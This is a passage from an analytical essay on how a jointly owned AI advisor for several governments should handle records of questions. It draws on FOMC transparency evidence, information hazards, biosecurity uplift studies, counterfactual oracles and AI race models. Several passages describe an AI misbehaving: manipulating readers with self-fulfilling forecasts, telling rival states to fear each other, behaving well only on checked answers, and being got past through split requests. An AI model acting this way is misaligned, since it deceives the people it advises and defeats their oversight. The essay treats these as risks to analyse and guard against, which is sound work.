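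The record of dissent at the FOMC fits the prediction about private meetings. Swank and colleagues used Meade's data to compare 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, leaving out 1993.

| Disagreements with the chairman's proposal | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against it | 35 | 13 |
| Votes against it by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Objections voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 |
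| Objections voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Objections followed by a vote in favour | 27 | 16 |

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had earlier tested whether publication makes members more reluctant to disagree, and found that they disagreed with the chairman less after the change. Swank and colleagues also checked whether the later decisions were simply easier. They don't seem to have been, because the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five in the earlier one, and seven of the later changes were increases, which are usually less popular.

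The Fed's governors changed their behaviour most. In *Truth from Lies*, Calomiris and Mamaysky (2019) report that governors cast 208 of the 449 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 onwards. They believe that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. This would be easier for governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington as the chairman, than for the regional presidents, who are spread across the country. Both writers criticise the Fed's present habits and want it to follow an announced strategy, but the difference between governors and presidents is large.

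Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, confirmed that private talks took place. At first, Greenspan visited the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he favoured. Later he did this at a Monday meeting of the governors, the day before the full committee met. According to Meyer, the governors questioned one another more freely there than at the official meeting, where members gave prepared speeches. The regional presidents did not take part.

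But Meyer joined after the rule changed, so he could not compare these talks with what happened before 1993. The fall in dissenting votes is also hard to explain by publication alone, because the Fed was already publishing the votes and kept only the discussion secret. Greenspan's growing authority could have reduced dissent in both the votes and the discussion.

Private talks in Washington can't fully explain the change in how members spoke. When Hansen and colleagues removed all the governors except Greenspan from their data, the main differences between newcomers and veterans grew. The regional presidents, who did not attend the Monday meetings, had evidently reacted to publication too.

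### Should the first discussion go unrecorded?

Kevin Warsh, a former governor whom President Trump chose to lead the Fed in 2026, wants members to be able to make up their minds off the record. In a 2023 interview reported by Reuters, he said members hedge because they don't want to look wrong in hindsight. He would stop recording the early debate and publish a transcript only of the final round, in which members explain their votes.

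The Bank of England adopted a similar rule after Warsh reviewed its practices in 2014. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day, and the Bank publishes no transcript of that discussion. On the second day they explain their positions, mostly from prepared scripts, and the Bank publishes the transcript eight years later. Hansen and colleagues approve of this division. Publishing a prepared script does little harm, since its author has already done the thinking, and the prospect of publication encourages people to prepare it well.

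In the United States, the change could damage public trust because people are used to seeing the full transcripts. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Reuters that suspicion would grow once people learned the Fed was turning off its recorder. According to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*, Warsh asked a group of experts to review the Fed's minutes and transcripts, among other things, and expected the group's recommendations by the end of 2026.

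An advisor's members could copy this rule by letting each of them explore a subject in confidence and recording only a final question and its answer. That would spare officials the embarrassment of clumsy early questions. But it would also defeat the security purpose of the record, because A could plan its whole blockade in confidence and then record a harmless question about shipping. The Fed doesn't face this danger because its committee members are colleagues rather than rival states, and none of them can use an unrecorded debate to prepare an attack on another.

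### When governments meet or take advice

Governments also move their disagreements out of public meetings. Swank and colleagues give the example of the Netherlands, where parliament debates in public but politicians settle many decisions in private beforehand. Dutch parties promise before elections to debate in public, then go back to settling decisions in private once they have formed a government.

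The UN Security Council divides its work in a similar way. It publishes a word-for-word record of its public meetings, but its members also hold closed consultations, which leave no official record. They often use the public meeting to vote on a text they have already negotiated and to explain their votes. Diplomats have more reasons to talk privately first than the experts in Swank and colleagues' model, because they are bargaining for their governments as well as protecting their reputations. If a government reveals in public what it would settle for, it can hardly ask for more afterwards.

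An advisor's members could easily hold such private talks with one another. A and C might agree by telephone which of them would ask about fuel stocks, and the record would show the question but not the reason for it. But to get the advisor's answer, they would still have to ask on the record, or else use another AI system.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a closer precedent because it belongs jointly to its member governments and advises them one at a time. Its economists normally visit a country every year, question officials about the economy and write a report with recommendations. The report goes to an executive board that represents all the members. The government concerned decides whether the public may see it, and can ask the IMF to remove material that might disturb financial markets. This resembles a record open to all the members, with a separate decision about public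 release.

This could keep advice about C's bonds from private bidders, but the representatives of other governments would already have read it. C's finance ministry might therefore play down the trouble at a weak bank when the economists visited. The economists also have a reason to soften their criticism, because they will need the ministry's help again next year.

The comparison with the IMF is weakest for questions about strategy. IMF economists examine much the same subjects in every country, so a chapter on banks reveals little about what a government is planning. A joint advisor's members choose their own questions, which reveal more about their plans. Members would probably guard those questions more closely than they guard their conversations with the IMF.

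### The adviser's caution and the asker's

At the FOMC, the same people ask questions and give advice, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from each role. With a joint advisor, the members ask the questions and the AI system gives the advice. Unlike a newcomer to the committee, the AI has no career to protect, so much of Greenspan's warning doesn't apply to its answers.

Pressure on the advisor's operators could still make its answers more cautious. Suppose the advisor tells C that A's currency is likely to collapse, and A reads this in the open record. A might demand that the operators train the advisor to avoid such forecasts. If the operators gave way, every member would get blander answers, including on questions that had nothing to do with A. If consultations were confidential, A would not see the forecast and would have less to complain about. The members could reduce this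 pressure by forbidding changes to the advisor in response to a single unwelcome answer.

The officials who type the questions do have careers. A hypothetical junior official in C's treasury suspects a flaw in the plan for a bond auction. There is a 10 per cent chance that the suspicion is right, in which case asking the advisor would save C 100 and earn the official credit worth 5. If it is wrong, asking would cause the official embarrassment worth 1. The expected credit is 0.5 and the expected embarrassment is 0.9, so the official stays silent and C loses an expected saving of 10.

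The figures are invented, but the mismatch is realistic, because officials bear most of the embarrassment while their government gets most of the benefit. The fall in questions at the FOMC, which was largest among newcomers, is consistent with this mismatch. The mismatch could matter more for an advisor than for a committee. People often work out what they need from an AI system by asking a vague question and refining it, and an official who asks only polished questions loses much of that benefit. The official could make up for some of the loss by preparing better, for instance by gathering C's latest debt figures before asking.

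Confidential consultation would only partly solve this problem. The official's own superiors could still read the questions, and they have more influence over the official's career than a reader in B does. The FOMC evidence can't show which readers matter most, because publication exposed members to colleagues, politicians, financial markets and future employers at once. Publication also came after a five-year delay, whereas under an open record other governments would read the question immediately. That could make officials more cautious, but the public might never see the question, which could make officials less cautious.

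The members could protect individual officials and still publish the information that deters governments from seeking a secret advantage. To spot preparations for a blockade, B and C need to know that a question came from A, but they rarely need to know which person in A's navy asked it. The record could therefore name the member and leave out the individual. Each government could also promise not to use the record in decisions about promotion, though outsiders would find that promise hard to check. Some questions would still embarrass A's government, so its ministers might tell their staff to clear every question with them first. That would recreate the private meeting before the public one, and B and C would see only the questions that A's ministers had approved.

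## Which answers would be dangerous for every member to hold?

An ordinary, innocent question from an official in A's health ministry could produce a dangerous answer. To design a vaccine that lasts, the advisor may have to work out how the virus could change to escape it. Under an open record, B and C would also hold that analysis, and so would anyone who stole it from them.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of spreading true information, partly by the form the information takes. Three of these forms matter most for a joint advisor.

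### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, or just the news that something is possible, which may be enough for a capable laboratory to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one especially harmful possibility. This can increase the risk even if the information is already public, because it saves an attacker from searching through many other options.

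Editing the record would reduce some of these hazards more than others. The members could remove the technical details from A's answer, but a one-line summary might still convey the idea. Even the question could draw attention. If A asks how a particular virus might escape its vaccine, C learns that A thinks this virus is worth worrying about.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described dangerously detailed answers from chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. But public information can still pose an attention hazard, since picking out the worst possibilities from the literature is itself a form of help. One of the experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said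 a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The members therefore couldn't judge from the question alone whether an answer was safe to share.

Secrecy can draw attention too, as it did when Flerov noticed that American physics journals had stopped publishing on fission. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire. If the record showed every answer except one about a particular virus, the gap would draw attention to that virus. The members could instead withhold all detailed answers about viruses, along with the exact questions, so that a gap would reveal only the general subject. But C's scientists would then lose many harmless and useful answers.

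### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a dangerous answer has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it or letting it leak, whatever the other holders do. The chance that at least one of N holders does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

The table compares this with a chance of 0.1 per cent for each holder. The last row covers roughly every state in the world.

| Holders | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
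|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 190 | 85% | 17% |

These figures are for a single answer. If three members shared ten such answers and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one misuse or leak would be 26 per cent at the higher rate.

The risk of a leak may also depend more on the number of readers than on the number of governments. If 50 officials in each of 20 governments could read an answer, it would have 1,000 readers. Even if each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent. Limiting the readers within each government could therefore matter as much as limiting the number of governments.

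The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the members might store the record with the same software, and one flaw would then expose every copy. If half of each member's 1 per cent risk came from such a shared weakness, the total risk would fall from 18 to 10 per cent for 20 members, and from 85 to 62 per cent for 190. If all the risk were shared, adding members would not increase it.

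The members are also unlikely to be equally risky. If 19 were safe and the other had a 20 per cent chance of misusing the answer, the average risk would still be 1 per cent and the total 20 per cent. Excluding that government would remove the danger, but the others would have to know which one it was.

A rate of 1 per cent may be too high for deliberate misuse. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill. But many governments already employ people with the skill, and a government's intentions can change with a new leader or a war. Once B has read an answer, A can't take it back if B's government changes.

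### Leaks with good intentions

A member might release a dangerous answer because it believed the world would be better off. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite.

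Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. Several people can each take some action on their own, and all of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the effects. A harmful action will happen if even one of them is too optimistic about it, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

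In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If releasing an answer has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each member has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that release would do good. The formula for leaks then gives a 40 per cent chance that at least one of three members releases the answer, and a 97 per cent chance with 20.

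A majority vote would help a great deal, because two of the three members would have to make the same mistake, with only about a 7 per cent chance of that happening. But the members would have to abide by the result, and each would need to know enough about the answer to vote on it. Under an open record, they would all have read the answer before the vote, so they could decide only whether to release it to outsiders.

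This calculation also depends on the members' errors being independent, and a joint advisor could easily make them similar. If all three members asked it whether release was safe, they might all believe the same mistaken reply. A lone optimist would then be less likely, but the vote would offer much less protection because the majority would share the mistake.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block an action. Under Euratom's rule, the most cautious state sets the level of secrecy, so a single member that overestimated the danger could keep a useful answer from the public.

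Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, yet many people now admire him for it. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. But Ellsberg's example is a weak argument for leaking a weapon design, because his leak exposed what a government had done, and a weapon design would give the public much less to hold a government to account for.

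### Could a member use a dangerous answer?

A dangerous answer does little harm if nobody who reads it can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this question. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

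The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had them did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who didn't have them (6.6 per cent). People with the models did tend to get further before they failed. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success.

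Bad advice could be part of the explanation. Homeland Security News Wire lists a later analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A more capable advisor would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so the trial gives limited reassurance about such an advisor.

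Other evidence is less comforting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on tasks done entirely on a computer. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult laboratory procedure. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

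A joint advisor's members would not be novices, however, so trials of amateurs can't show how much a government laboratory would gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of this evidence, concludes that AI currently helps more with digital work than with physical work, and argues that researchers should measure the effect separately for each kind of user. A state may gain proportionally less than a novice, but even a small improvement could matter more because the state has specialists, equipment and private data.

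Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the readers who gain most from a dangerous publication are those who can apply the knowledge but not discover it for themselves. If member A already has the best weapons laboratories and member C has none, the member to worry about may be B, whose laboratories fall in between.

A highly capable advisor would widen this middle group in both directions. A would gain too if the advisor discovered something that even A's best scientists could not have found. And by answering follow-up questions, the advisor might teach C to apply knowledge that C could not have used from a written report.

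### When defenders need the answer

Keeping a dangerous answer secret can also leave people exposed to a threat they could have prevented. While surveying B's power grid, the advisor might find a flaw in control software that A and C also use. If the advisor told only B, A and C would remain vulnerable.

For each piece of knowledge, Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publishing it would help attackers and defenders. They first ask how likely each side is to get the knowledge anyway. They then ask whether a good defence exists and how much it would cost to put in place everywhere.

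Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can usually write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw themselves. Physical weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

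Some knowledge does little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If every member received such a blueprint, they would have more ways to attack one another but could hardly defend themselves any better.

By this test, the members should split B's grid survey. A and C need to know about the shared software flaw, preferably once a repair exists, but they have no defensive use for a list of B's substations that lack spare parts. The members could also split the vaccine answer by sharing the finished vaccine and a test that detects new variants, and withholding the analysis of how the virus might escape. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because an attacker can sometimes study a detection method to learn how to evade it.

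AI companies already make a similar distinction between users. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. But according to an announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic promised trusted access to their models when the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026. The lab is meant to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The companies seem to have judged that defenders need some help that the public should not get.

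This works because a company can vet a laboratory and withdraw its access later. It would be harder among members of equal standing. Member A would object if the others classed B's scientists as defenders but not A's own. Many government laboratories also do both kinds of work.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A true answer can also do harm by changing people's behaviour. If the advisor forecast that A's currency would probably collapse, the finance ministries of B and C might sell their holdings to protect themselves and so cause the collapse.

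*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a company that will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If somebody does, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A published forecast of 6 therefore produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A system designed to make its published forecast accurate would announce 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate only because publishing it raised the profit by three quarters.

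This gives a system rewarded for accuracy a reason to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the forecast, waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the forecast, F is the outcome, S is a score that is highest on average for an honest forecast, and I is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle can't gain from influencing readers, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts it, the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes.

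In the example, this oracle would forecast a profit of 6. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way, its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. Readers would therefore have to treat the answer as describing a world in which they had not read it. The forecast could be further from what happens as more members read and react to it.

Joint ownership creates further difficulties for this design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the machine hides an answer, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If members consulted the machine in confidence, C could unknowingly repeat a question whose answer it had just hidden from A. An open record would let C see that A had already asked. But it would also show everyone the question, so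 B might prepare for a blockade merely because A had asked about one, even with the answer hidden.

The machine also needs an outcome to score. To find out whether a rival would give in to a blockade, A would occasionally have to mount one without seeing the advisor's forecast. The design works much better for questions that events will settle anyway, such as next month's freight rates.

Some forecasts should prove wrong because people act on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that help prevent them. If the advisor warns of a fuel shortage and all the members increase production, the shortage may never come. Publishing this warning is useful because more readers can help prevent the shortage. Publishing the currency forecast is dangerous because each reader's attempt to protect itself makes the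 collapse more likely.

### One persuasive mistake for everyone

An answer could also be false, either by accident or because the advisor was pursuing its own aim. If the advisor published every answer, all members would receive the false one at once and might act on it before anyone noticed it was false.

There is good evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in experiments with nearly 7,000 people. Participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a short text conversation. AI moved their views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and it raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

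Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. AI's effect on their views mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later.

The participants were members of the public talking to systems instructed to persuade them, so the numbers don't transfer directly to officials reading a technical answer. But AI normally wrote almost 300 words per message, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports adopting, as a precaution, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. Such an oracle could tell C whether to postpone a bond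 auction, but it couldn't give A a vaccine design.

Short answers can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that two oracles that each give half of an answer could together deliver a harmful message that neither could send alone, if neither half can be checked by itself. An open record would let readers combine the pieces that A, B and C had received. Confidential consultation would keep the pieces separate, but would also let a manipulative advisor tell A that B was arming and tell B that A was. If A and B could both read the record, they would at least see that the advisor was telling each of them to fear the other.

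One argument for openness is that more readers can catch more mistakes, provided they check independently. If each reader independently had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a mistake, three readers would have a 27 per cent chance of catching it and 20 readers an 88 per cent chance. This is the same formula as for leaks, and it also fails when readers are not independent. If they all relied on the advisor to explain its answer, they could all miss the same mistake. Adding readers also wouldn't help if none of them could understand the answer.

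How well people can check an answer depends on the subject. A computer can check some mathematical proofs, and events eventually confirm or refute a forecast. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, then thoroughly testing a random sample of the answers. The testers should choose the sample after the advisor has answered, so that the advisor can't behave well only on the answers that will be tested. If 1,000 tested answers were all correct, the members could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the rest were wrong. At 10,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to 30 wrong answers.

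This method would also rule out the questions for which a superhuman advisor is most valuable. When people could not have answered a question themselves, they might compare answers from several very different systems, which are less likely to give the same deceptive answer. Strategic advice is even harder to check, since A may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better. For such questions, members have little reason to expect more readers to find the mistakes.

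### Screening answers and askers

The members could use an automatic filter to check each answer before it enters the record. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous answers but wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones. At 10,000 answers a day, it would stop about 100 harmless answers for every dangerous one and let a dangerous one through about every 20 days. Human reviewers could release the harmless answers, but they would have to read the dangerous ones too, and would then hold them themselves.

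Members might also try to defeat the filter. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, though finding them had become harder. A member could split up a dangerous request as easily as A could split its blockade question, so the filter would need to compare each new answer with the member's earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can prevent someone from using AI to try to develop weapons.

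A filter that only controls what enters the record also doesn't stop the member that asked from getting a dangerous answer. Confidential consultation limits that answer to one member, but that member sought it out and may be much more likely than the others to misuse it.

Suppose an asker who consults the advisor in confidence has a 10 per cent chance of misusing the answer. An open record would cut this to 2 per cent because the other members would be watching, but each of them would have a 1 per cent chance of misusing or leaking the answer. The total risk under an open record would then be 4 per cent with three members and 19 per cent with 20. On these invented figures, an open record is safer than confidentiality for groups of up to nine members and more dangerous for larger ones.

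The advisor could refuse to give the most dangerous answers to anyone, including the asker. That would avoid both risks, but it would also deny the answers to members that needed them for defence. It would protect nobody if the asker could get the same answer from another system.

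## Would members take their sensitive questions to private AI systems?

The joint advisor can refuse a question, or show the answer to every member, only if someone brings the question to the advisor. If member A doesn't want B and C to read its question about a blockade, it can ask its own AI system instead. A's choice depends on how much disclosure would hurt A and how much worse the private system is.

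### When is a question worth hiding?

Let V be the value of the joint advisor's answer to a member, and D the member's loss from letting the others see the exchange. Let W be the value of the best private answer, and K the cost of getting it, including computers, staff and the risk of trouble with the other members. The member asks the joint advisor when

V − D > W − K

Suppose V is 10, W is 8 and K is 1, so the member gets a net value of 7 from the private system. If the member's loss from disclosure is 2, the joint advisor gives it a net value of 8, and the member uses the joint advisor. If the loss is 4, the joint advisor's net value falls to 6, and the member uses the private system instead. The member will accept a loss from disclosure of up to V − W + K, which here is 3.

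That limit falls as private systems improve. In the table, V and K stay the same. The loss from disclosure is 1 for A's vaccine design, 4 for B's survey of its own grid, 6 for C's reserve price and 8 for A's blockade question. These figures are invented.

| Value of the private answer | Highest disclosure cost a member accepts | Questions that stay with the joint advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | All four |
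| 4 | 7 | Vaccine, grid, reserve price |
| 6 | 5 | Vaccine, grid |
| 8 | 3 | Vaccine |

Member A would take its question about a blockade to a private AI system first, although it is the one members B and C most want to see. Those two members might then read thousands of harmless questions and wrongly conclude that A had nothing to hide.

A would also keep its right to read the answers B and C received, much as Celera could use the public genome data without giving any back. The members could let A read only as many answers as it asks questions, but A could meet any quota with questions that aren't sensitive, such as ones about vaccines.

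Confidential consultation reduces D, so A has less reason to leave. B and C still wouldn't see the blockade question, but the advisor could refuse to answer it, and a query log could record that A had used the advisor. If A ran its own system instead, A would decide what that system refuses. For the most sensitive questions, confidentiality may therefore leave the group with more control than an open record would. But D stays high if A suspects that the member hosting the computers can read its questions.

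Members also differ in the quality of their private systems. Suppose A has a national laboratory whose answers are worth 9 and cost 1 to get, while C's private system gives answers worth 5 that cost 2. A will accept up to 2 in harm from disclosure, and C up to 7. If each has a question whose disclosure would do 4 in harm, A hides its question and C discloses its own. An open record could then mostly expose members with weaker private systems to those with stronger ones.

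Individual officials face the same choice as their governments. A junior official in C's treasury who is afraid of looking foolish could paste a question about the bond auction into a commercial chatbot, even if C has forbidden it. The question would then be in the hands of a private company, whereas the Fed's governors kept their disagreements inside the Fed when they moved them into unrecorded meetings.

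### How good are private systems in late 2026?

The most useful private systems for secret work are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so no outside company sees the questions. A member could also rent a stronger closed model, but would have to trust the company that runs it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, so the estimates don't suggest that open models are catching up.

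The lag seems longer in some of the areas that matter most to governments. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning in September. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured a cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had earlier found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

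Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's overall estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may lower the models' scores.

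Even a model that is months behind the best may be good enough for members' sensitive questions. In October 2026, Epoch reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, says the latest open models can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's closed models so profitable.

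A member can also wait for private systems to improve. If the joint advisor is as good as the best closed models, and private systems lag four months behind those models, A could get an equally good answer in private by waiting that long. Suppose the answer is worth 10 today and loses 5 per cent of its value each month. It is still worth 8.1 after four months and 7.0 after seven. A can probably wait that long to plan a blockade, but C needs to set its reserve price before the auction, which will be over by then.

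Some members would have more reason to use the joint advisor if companies withheld their strongest cyber capabilities from most customers, as they already limit some help with biology to trusted laboratories. B might then have no good private way to survey its grid, and it would bring the survey to a joint advisor with those capabilities, even under an open record. A member home to one of these companies might get full access anyway, which would widen the gap between members' private options.

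All this assumes that the joint advisor is at the frontier, but a consortium of mid-sized economies might build a weaker one. If its answers were worth 8 and private answers 10, with K still at 1, members would use private systems even for questions they could disclose without harm.

### Can the members close off the alternative?

One remedy is a monopoly on advanced AI. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require approval for any training run above 10^27 calculations. Approved developers would have to accept oversight to verify that their models weren't learning to automate AI research. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the project and its members.

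To enforce the monopoly, inspectors would have to verify that nobody had secretly exceeded the limit, but they wouldn't need to look at anyone's questions. The limit would still allow today's private systems. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from early 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, about 1/170 of the limit. The draft also rewards members with the right to buy advanced chips, which they could use to run private models.

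Better training methods would weaken the limit further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep private systems at their current capability, the project would have to lower its limit to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. The draft lets the project change the limit, but each reduction would prohibit something developers had been free to do.

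Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards AI that is far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and monitor those above 10^22. Verification would take several steps:

- Governments would track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory.
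- Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.
- Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers would help reveal whether researchers were working on banned methods.

These measures would stop private systems from improving, but members could keep using the ones they have. An inspector who found A running an approved model wouldn't learn that A was asking it about a blockade. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling how people use existing models would require more invasive measures, which is one reason they want to halt development early. Small computers are another gap, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best systems within a year.

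The halt would also stop the members from improving their own advisor, unless they exempted it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once a globally monitored development project exists. Exempting the advisor sooner would widen its lead over private systems but would also continue the development that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

Members can also make private systems less attractive by penalising their use. If the other members have a chance d of catching A and impose a penalty L, A's expected loss from asking elsewhere rises by dL. Suppose a private answer to A's blockade question is worth 8, and A would lose 8 from disclosure in the shared system. To keep the question in the shared system, dL must exceed 5. With a penalty of 20, the chance of detection must be above 25 per cent.

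That would be hard, because the others would have to show that A had put this particular question to a private system. They couldn't penalise A just for having one, since governments use AI for routine work. A rule broad enough to cover the blockade might also punish B for privately studying its own grid, which threatens nobody.

Members might also stay if the joint advisor were so much better that secrecy wasn't worth the loss in quality. For the blockade question, its answer would have to be worth more than 15, if the disclosure cost stayed at 8. But a better plan is also a bigger loss when rivals read it. If disclosure destroys a fixed share q of the answer's value, A stays when

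(1 − q)V > W − K

The table keeps W − K at 7 and shows how valuable the joint advisor's answer would have to be. The shares match the earlier disclosure costs.

| Question | Share of value lost to disclosure | Joint answer must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| A's vaccine design | 10% | 7.8 |
| B's grid survey | 40% | 11.7 |
| C's reserve price | 60% | 17.5 |
| A's blockade | 80% | 35 |

If disclosure destroyed all of an answer's value, no improvement in quality would be enough to keep the question in the shared system. Better answers could therefore keep B's survey there much more easily than A's blockade plan.

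The members would have to keep checking that their advisor was still well ahead of private systems. They could test commercial and open-weight models, but not a secret system in A's national laboratory. They would also have to make sure that nobody had copied the advisor. Forethought's draft proposes guarding against this by encrypting the weights and giving each founder only part of them.

### What if members start building their own?

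Members that want privacy might build their own AI systems, more powerful than existing models. Doing so could draw them into the race that joint ownership was supposed to prevent. An open record might then affect how dangerous that race was by showing members where their rivals stood.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, which teams can win by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

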